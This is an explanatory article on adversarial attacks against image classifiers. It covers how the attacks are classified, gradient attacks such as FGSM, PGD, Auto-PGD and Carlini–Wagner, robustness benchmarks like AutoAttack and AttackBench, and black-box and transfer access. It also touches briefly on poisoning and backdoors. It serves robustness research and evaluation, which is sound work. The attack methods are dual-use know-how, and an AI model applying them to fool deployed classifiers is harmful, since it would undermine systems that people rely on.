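# Kinds of adversarial attack and defence for image classifiers, and the trade-off between attack success and visibility

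## What adversarial examples are and how attacks are classified

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while its true label stays the same. In the standard illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the photograph, and the classifier labels it "gibbon", although people still see the same panda. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the phenomenon with a panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives two reasons to care about the phenomenon. An attacker might exploit it, and it suggests that neural networks are not robust.

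### What an image classifier computes

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. An image with n numbers is a point x in n-dimensional space, and an image classifier is a function f that maps each point to one of k labels.

In nearly all of this research, f is a neural network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces k scores, one per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the output label is the class with the highest probability.

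Training sets the network's weights to reduce the loss, J(x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on an image x with correct label y. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss changes as that weight alone increases. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these slopes, working from the output layer back through the network. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

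Training uses backpropagation to work out how to change the weights to reduce the loss. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value, written ∇ₓJ. These slopes show which pixel values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss fastest, and a gradient-based attack uses them to alter the image.

### The definition, and the assumption inside it

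Take an image x with true label y that the network classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, an array of numbers the size of the image. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example within a budget ε if it meets four conditions:

- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model makes an error;
- every value in x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid image;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the size of the change, by some stated distance, stays within the budget;
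- the true label of x + δ is still y.

A program can check the first three, but the fourth depends on what people would call the picture, and researchers seldom ask them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and assumed that a small perturbation cannot change an object's category. That assumption is uncontroversial for a shift of one or two brightness levels per pixel, but it weakens as ε grows. An attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would then be right to label it "gibbon".

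The four conditions do not require the change to be invisible, though the literature is divided on this point. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as imperceptible to humans. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that the perturbation should be minimal. Early researchers looked for the smallest change because they wanted to measure how sensitive networks are, whereas a real attacker would make as large a change as the situation allows. The second view seems easier to work with, because whether people notice a change depends on the observers and cannot be settled by a definition.

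The fourth condition also excludes some images that Yuan and colleagues include, because these images have no true label to preserve. They look like noise or abstract patterns to people, but networks assign them to a class with at least 99.6% confidence.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

An attacker who uses adversarial examples changes only the inputs to a trained model, not the model itself. Security researchers call this evasion. The standard reference for these terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It distinguishes evasion from two other families of attack. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training by inserting or modifying training data or by tampering with the model's parameters. In a privacy attack, the adversary extracts information,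 such as a working copy of the model or whether a certain person's record was in the training set.

Backdoor attacks have features of both poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. The second step looks like evasion, but it works only because of the first, so Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor attacks as poisoning.

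### From spam filters to image networks

The idea of adversarial examples is older than the name. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who edits messages. Each edit has a cost, and the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that gets the message through, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage". They assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice. Biggio and Roli date the field from this paper. Vassilev and colleagues trace it further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but that work concerns learning from examples that an opponent has corrupted, so it is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

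Early attacks worked against linear filters, and for a time non-linear classifiers looked safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive evasion devised for the study succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers and turned out to be weak. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and reposted in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead used the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score. They moved a malicious sample step by step in the direction that lowered the score, and pulled it back whenever it went beyond a set maximum distance from the original. This evaded non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, even when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier on similar data and compute the gradient there.

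Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method in the same year, but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to interpret what deep image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would switch an image's label. They expected to see the object or its background visibly altered, but the changes they found were almost invisible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, showed that linear classifiers have the same problem, which many readers had thought was specific to deep networks.

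### Three axes for sorting attacks

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. Most evasion attacks can be distinguished by what the attacker optimises, what the attacker knows about the model, and the size and shape of the change the attacker may make.

**Optimisation goal.** Two problems dominate, and they are near mirror images.

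Minimum-change attack: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Fixed-budget attack: maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-change attack produces an image that has only just crossed into the wrong class. Biggio and colleagues noted that a defender can undo such an attack by slightly adjusting the decision threshold, so they preferred to use the whole budget to produce a confident error. A minimum-change attack is measured by the distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack is measured by its success rate at one ε, which is the share of originally correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Papers differ in how they calculate this rate. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, divides by all the adversarial examples, which overstates the success of an untargeted attack if the pool includes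 images that the model misclassified from the start.

Either problem can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Yuan and colleagues explain that untargeted attacks are easier because the attacker has more directions to choose from. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Older security papers use "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli, for example, use it only for attacks on particular samples or users, and call attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label "error-specific".

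**Knowledge of the model.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and can compute ∇ₓJ directly. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model but can usually send it images and read its outputs. Grey-box and black-box attackers can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and use it on the real one, which is called a transfer attack.

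The budget limits the size of δ, which most papers measure with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed, though some researchers, including Serban and colleagues, count changed pixels instead.

What a given ε means depends on the images. Two datasets carry most of the results. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, of which researchers nearly always use a subset with 1,000 classes. Models commonly take these photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The norms can rank the same changes very differently, as two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show:

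| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

A perturbation limit ε means little unless the norm and dataset are also given. Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white has almost the same ℓ2 norm as changing every value in the image by 8/255. But the single-pixel change is about thirty times larger in ℓ∞ and about a thousand times smaller in ℓ0. The ℓ2 norm also grows with image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

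### How other taxonomies divide the field

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is broader. It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Nearly all adversarial image attacks are alike on the first three dimensions. They happen at deployment, they aim for an integrity violation (the system gives wrong outputs, as opposed to becoming unavailable or leaking data), and the attacker controls the test data, sometimes with query access. Only the attacker's knowledge varies. The norm and the optimisation goal appear in the descriptions of individual attacks but are not dimensions of the taxonomy. This is reasonable for an organisation listing its risks, but it leaves out most of what matters when comparing two attacks on the same classifier.

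The surveys that focus on adversarial examples come closer to the three axes. Yuan and colleagues classify attacks by whether they minimise the perturbation or only constrain it, which is the same as the optimisation axis. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) treat every attack as an optimisation problem plus a search method, and argue that researchers can build new attacks by swapping parts. They list imperceptibility among the attacker's goals, while Guo and colleagues express it as the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

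The word on which they disagree most is "black-box".

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | What a black-box attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | stage, goals, capabilities, knowledge | minimal or no knowledge; possibly queries |
| Biggio and Roli | goal, knowledge, capability | queries, plus a rough idea of the task, features and data |
| Serban and colleagues | goals and capabilities, with knowledge under capabilities | no knowledge, but use of the model as an oracle |
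| Assion and colleagues | threat model, attack strategy | three grades of query access, or, in "full" black-box, no queries at all |
| Guo and colleagues | knowledge, mechanism, objective, domain | inputs and outputs only |
| Yuan and colleagues | threat model, perturbation, benchmark | outputs only, as labels or confidence scores |

Researchers disagree about which attacks count as black-box. An attacker can train a substitute model on similar photographs, compute a perturbation on that model, and use it against the target without any earlier queries to the target. Assion and colleagues would call this full black-box, and Vassilev and colleagues list such transfers among the black-box methods. Biggio and Roli put attacks with substitute models mainly under grey-box. They doubt that zero knowledge exists at all, because anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels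 and that its training images showed animals. Two papers can therefore both report a "black-box" success rate when one attacker had thousands of queries and the other had none.

The term "white-box" is also ambiguous, though less so. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the training data in their general definition, and they give an attacker who has the weights but not the data as an example of grey-box. In their section on white-box evasion, however, they require knowledge of only the architecture and parameters, as Guo and colleagues do. The difference matters little for evasion, since the weights are enough to compute the gradient. Knowledge of the defence matters more. Serban and colleagues include it in white-box access, and Vassilev and colleagues say their definition covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

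### One attack on all three axes

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the most familiar attack and takes one line:

x + δ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Guo and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a robin that the network VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. With ε = 4/255, the network mislabels the altered photograph. In this form, FGSM is an untargeted, white-box, fixed-budget attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

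Each of those settings can change independently. If the attacker computes the gradient on a substitute network and sends the resulting image to VGG-19, this becomes a black-box transfer attack with the same goal and budget. If the attacker drops the sign function and scales the gradient to length ε, the budget becomes ℓ2, but the attack still needs the weights. Keeping the direction and searching for the smallest ε that flips the label gives a crude minimum-change attack. To make FGSM targeted, the attacker uses the desired wrong label in the loss and steps in the opposite direction.

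Yuan and colleagues classify FGSM as neither minimising nor constraining the perturbation. Its formula contains no separate constraint because a single step of size ε cannot exceed the perturbation budget. Attacks that take many steps need an explicit rule to stay within it.

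## Attacks classified by optimisation goal

A fixed-budget attack maximises the loss J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, and a minimum-change attack minimises ‖δ‖p subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y. In both, every pixel value of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1.

In principle, a perfect solution to the minimum-change problem would also solve the fixed-budget problem. If the smallest perturbation that changes a correctly classified image's label is larger than ε, no attack with budget ε can succeed on that image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated ε, so anyone who knew the smallest perturbation for every image could calculate it for any ε. But no practical attack finds the true optimum on a large network, so attacks differ mostly in how their searches fall short of it.

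The minimum-change problem is the harder one for gradient methods. As Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out, the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y is not differentiable. The label stays the same for a while and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. The usual remedy is to turn the condition into a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The function g is positive while the classifier labels the image correctly and falls to zero as the image reaches the boundary of a wrong class. The constant c sets how much distance from the original image the attacker will accept to cause an error.

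### A linear example

For example, a two-class model might compute a score s(x) = w·x + b and label an image "cat" when the score is positive. It has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of a cat scores 0.3. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. We assume for simplicity that adding δ keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

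With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full 0.031 against the sign of its weight. The 3,072 small effects then add up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96, and the score falls from 0.3 to −0.66, well into the wrong class. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically changes by about 0.01 × 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, which is far too little to change the class. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the aligned one is about 55 times as effective. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* relies mainly on this effect to argue that a plain linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

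The minimum-change attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that reduces the 0.3 margin to zero. In ℓ∞, its size is 0.3 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3/30.72 ≈ 0.0098, or about 2.5/255. In ℓ2, it is 0.3 divided by the Euclidean length of w, 0.3/0.554 ≈ 0.54. Both norms give the same perturbation here because all the weights have the same magnitude. With unequal weights, the ℓ2 solution would change the heavily weighted pixels more, while the ℓ∞ solution would still change every pixel by the same amount.

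The penalty form, with the squared ℓ2 distance, minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(s(x + δ), 0). If c = 1, the minimum lies only partway to the boundary, where the score is still about 0.15 and the label is unchanged. The solution reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.54, when c is 1.95, and stays there for larger values of c. An attacker who does not know the right c has to search for it, and this search accounts for much of the computation in penalty attacks.

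Biggio and colleagues objected to minimum-change attacks because an image exactly on the boundary is fragile. The high-confidence variant fixes this by replacing max(s, 0) with max(s, −κ), so that the penalty keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0.3, the attacker must push the score to −0.3, which doubles the ℓ2 distance to 1.08.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w, and it changes from point to point. The attacks below handle this variation in different ways.

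### Fixed-budget attacks: FGSM and PGD

FGSM, the one-step attack from the previous section, computes the gradient only once and so treats the network as if it were the linear model above. If the loss were linear within the budget, no ℓ∞ attack could do better.

Deep networks are less linear than the linear explanation of adversarial examples suggests. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same region, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. This counts against the linear explanation more than against FGSM as an attack, since the attack needs only a roughly useful direction. The direction is often useful. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,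 one network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

But FGSM gains little from a larger perturbation budget, ε. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate on ImageNet of around 63–69% for every ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Increasing ε presumably helps so little because the gradient is computed at the original image and is unreliable far from it.

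Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount η. The projection P then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, four steps in a constant direction use up the budget, and any later steps correct the direction. On the linear example, PGD would reach the same result as FGSM because the gradient never changes. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

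PGD became the standard test, but it still fails in ways that make weak models look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces these failures to two causes, one of which is the fixed step size η. Results depend heavily on η, and the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack. The paper's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found.

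The other cause is the cross-entropy loss. Let zᵢ be the network's score for class i before softmax, and pᵢ the probability after it. The gradient is:

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0. All the coefficients are then nearly zero, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can produce this effect, a form of gradient masking, by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes no label and removes no adversarial example. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks lowered it to 40.22%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial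 Attacks* (2025) discusses MIFPE, a loss designed to limit such rounding errors.

Two alternatives use the scores directly. The margin loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, so it turns positive exactly when the label changes. It still depends on the scale of the scores. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, written z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎, and so cancels the scale. They compared the three losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks:

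| Loss to maximise | Formula | Average robust accuracy, best standard PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | (maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Lower figures mean a stronger attack. On average, replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered them by four to five points, while the better step rule lowered them by only one or two. Much of the weakness of early PGD tests therefore seems to have come from the loss.

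### How a target changes the loss

Like targeted FGSM, targeted PGD replaces the true label in the loss with the wanted label t and takes steps that minimise J(x + δ, t). With the margin loss, the attacker maximises zₜ minus the highest other score. Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss has zₜ − z_y as its numerator, and its denominator also includes the fourth-highest score because the loss could otherwise become constant.

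Untargeted errors are the easier goal, but targeted attacks are often better at causing them. Croce and Hein ran one targeted attack at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and counted any error as a success. With the DLR loss, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For one defence, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted ones. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attacks, which had nine runs against the untargeted attack's five. But a twelve-point gap probably means that the untargeted search kept heading for the same wrong class when another was easier to reach. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better.

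### Minimum-change attacks: L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues found their almost invisible perturbations with the penalty form:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The attack is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. The attacker fixes c, runs the optimiser, checks whether the label is now t, and repeats with other values of c, keeping the smallest change that worked. The attack is slow because each value of c needs a full optimisation. The cross-entropy loss also makes the change larger than necessary, because it keeps falling after the label has switched and the optimiser goes on altering the image to increase the classifier's confidence in t.

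DeepFool has no penalty at all. It applies the linear example over and over. At the current image, for each wrong class k, it computes how far the correct class is ahead, z_y − z_k, and the gradient of that lead. Dividing the lead by the length of the gradient gives the estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class k. DeepFool then steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries:

δ ← δ + (z_y − z_k) / ‖v‖₂² · v, where v = ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y

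The true boundary is curved, so the step usually misses it. DeepFool then recomputes everything at the new point and steps again until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation slightly to ensure the image is past the boundary. On the linear example, a single step gives the exact answer, 0.54. On a deep network, a few steps are normally enough. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that DeepFool produces smaller perturbations than L-BFGS or FGSM. Its weakness is that it stops at the first crossing, so if the early steps head for the wrong part of the boundary, no later step brings the image back towards the original.

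The Carlini–Wagner attack, from 2017, returns to the penalty form and replaces the loss. In its ℓ2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ, −κ )

for an untargeted error, or puts the highest score other than zₜ minus zₜ inside the outer maximum for a target t. While the correct class leads, the second term pushes the image towards the boundary. Once a wrong class leads by κ, that term is flat, and only the distance term is left to draw the image back towards the original. The image thus settles close to the point where the wrong class leads by exactly κ, which L-BFGS with cross-entropy could not ensure. Setting κ = 0 gives the plain minimum-change attack, and a larger κ gives the high-confidence variant. Carlini and Wagner also wrote each pixel value as (tanh(u) + 1)/2 and optimised over u, which can take any value, so the pixel always stays between 0 and 1. An outer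 search over c finds the smallest weight that still produces an error.

The Carlini–Wagner attack discredited defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, recall that the defence's designers had reported attack success falling to 0.5%, but Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 100% of the images with or without distillation. The attack takes a lot of computing time because, as Cinà and colleagues note, most implementations run for 10,000 steps by default, several times over, to find c.

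Most later minimum-change attacks do not use c. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes gradient steps like PGD, but after a success it shrinks the budget to just below the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands the budget. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) works similarly in ℓ2. Both are close to fixed-budget attacks, except that the budget changes during the attack, so the two families differ less in practice than in their formulas.

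### AutoAttack and the test of 49 published models

Every attack fails on some models, so Croce and Hein combined four into an ensemble called AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example for it.

| Component | What it does | Settings | Largest gap to the best component on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | fixed budget, untargeted | 100 steps | 89 points |
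| APGD with targeted DLR | fixed budget, nine targets | 100 steps per target | under 12 points |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | minimum change, nine targets | 100 steps per target | 59 points |
| Square Attack | fixed budget, random search without gradients | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

FAB is related to DeepFool in that it also works with a linear approximation of the boundary.

The results in the last column are the strongest reason to use an ensemble of attacks. For one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks cut that model's accuracy to 18.50%, lower than any one of them did alone, because they succeeded on partly different images.

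Croce and Hein then tested 49 models from recent defence papers. Forty-three had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks and six against ℓ2 attacks. In all but one case, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a test that needed much more computation, PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but hardly the large drops.

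The ensemble did this without being adapted to each defence, so most of the original evaluations must have been weak by the standards of the time. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, whose output varies from run to run, by averaging 20 gradients at every APGD step. Robust accuracy fell for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven of them.

They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Khan and colleagues recount the 49-model result but evaluate their own classifiers with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner instead of AutoAttack. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20. That is an upper bound on its robust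 accuracy, and the 49-model result suggests that a stronger test might well lower it.

### AttackBench: comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that propose a new attack nearly always report that it beats the older ones, but they use different models, code and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks fairly. They sorted about twenty gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, PGD and APGD, and minimum-change attacks, such as DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB, DDN and FMN. They then ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and up to four ImageNet models.

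Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (computing the output) and backward passes (computing the gradient). When an attack reached the limit, the benchmark kept the best adversarial example found so far. To put both families on the same scale, Cinà and colleagues converted the fixed-budget attacks into minimum-change ones. They ran each attack at a starting ε, doubled ε after a failure or halved it after a success, then narrowed the range by binary search.

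The score, called optimality, covers the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let A be the area under the curve that one attack produces, and A* the area under the curve of an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. Let ρ be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero. Then:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

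If ρε₀ is 0.9, A* is 0.30 and A is 0.36, the optimality is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation for any image, though a smaller one may exist.

Some of the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Family | Optimality | Success with no limit on size | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | fixed budget | 97.6% | 100% | 626 |
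| APGD | fixed budget | 97.5% | 100% | 712 |
| PGD without a random start | fixed budget | 94.6% | 99.9% | 692 |
| FGSM | fixed budget | 62.9% | 97.6% | 8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | minimum change | 62.5% | 86.2% | 2,314 |
| DeepFool | minimum change | 46.8% | 98.3% | 64 |

Fixed-budget attacks were thus the best at finding small ℓ∞ perturbations, even though each had to split its 2,000 passes among about ten values of ε. In ℓ2, DDN and APGD tied at 92.9% on CIFAR-10, and DDN ranked first on ImageNet. Carlini–Wagner's low score should be treated with some caution, because the attack was designed for long runs and Cinà and colleagues cut its search for c to fit the limit. The tested code also computed the gradients of two scores separately, so each step took two backward passes instead of one. FGSM's success rate is stronger evidence of a weak attack, because even with no limit on size, a single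 step in the gradient direction never found an error for 2.4% of the images.

Implementation mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. APGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in a widely used library, where the default of five restarts used up the passes too early. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy loss, scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used DLR loss, scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, some of which crashed the attack. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalised the gradient, so its raw size did not set the step length, and no first-ranked attack used a fixed step size.

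### Stronger attacks since AutoAttack

No single attack reached 100% in AttackBench, so there was room for improvement. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) introduces another change to the loss. Its probability margin attack (PMA) maximises p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class and p_y is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted combination of two other gradients, one that lowers the probability of the correct class and one that raises that of the leading wrong class, and the weights change during the attack. PMA first optimises one of the two probabilities alone, alternating which one from restart to restart, and then optimises their difference.

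On 29 leading RobustBench models, PMA combined with a targeted APGD always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, in about a quarter of the running time, but the differences were only 0.02 to 0.15 points. Xie and colleagues also ran PMA together with 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was at most 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack for nine of the models, and 0.99 points lower for the tenth. For models like these, AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figures seem close to the lowest that known gradient attacks can reach, and PMA's main advantage is speed. However, the PMA gradient, like that of cross-entropy, vanishes when p_y approaches 1. This matters little for the 29 models, which all had adversarial training (training on attacked images), but it could matter for a defence that inflates its scores.

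Unusual defences are a bigger problem for a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns defences that give the network extra "dummy" classes to absorb attacked images. AutoAttack drives the correct class's score below the highest other score, but a high dummy-class score can satisfy that condition without a real error. The attacker therefore has to know about the dummy classes and include them in the loss.

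Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, questioned the reliance on a single ε and built ensembles entirely from minimum-change attacks. They added a version of APGD that adapts its budget for each image, as FMN does. They used a greedy algorithm to choose the attacks and the number of passes for each, adding at each step whatever raised optimality most per extra pass. They built the ensembles using 17 models and kept 13 for testing.

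With 12,000 passes per image, the ensembles had a higher average optimality than AutoAttack in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. At the standard budgets, which favour AutoAttack because it is designed for a single ε, the ensembles did better in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 they were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test models and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensembles and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞ they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models and were 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack also often used fewer passes, between 192 and 6,691 per image in ℓ∞.

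The full curves also show how much a ranking can depend on the chosen ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models that changed places beyond the standard budget.

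## Attacks classified by knowledge of the model

A gradient attack needs ∇ₓJ, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the model's weights. Attackers without the weights have the same two goals, fixed-budget and minimum-change, but must find the direction of the perturbation another way.

| Access | What the attacker receives from the target | What replaces the exact gradient |
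|---|---|---|
| White-box | architecture and weights | nothing, since backpropagation gives it |
| Grey-box | part of the system, such as the architecture | the gradient of a close copy |
| Score-based black-box | a score for every class, per query | differences between scores |
| Decision-based black-box | one label per query | which side of the class boundary an image is on |
| Transfer | no response at all | the gradient of a substitute model |

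### White-box and grey-box access

A white-box attacker can compute all 150,528 slopes for a 224 × 224 colour image with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Few attackers have this access unless the developer publishes the weights. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. But such a test only works if the attack uses its knowledge well. In the AutoAttack tests, Square Attack, which uses only scores, found errors that gradient attacks missed.

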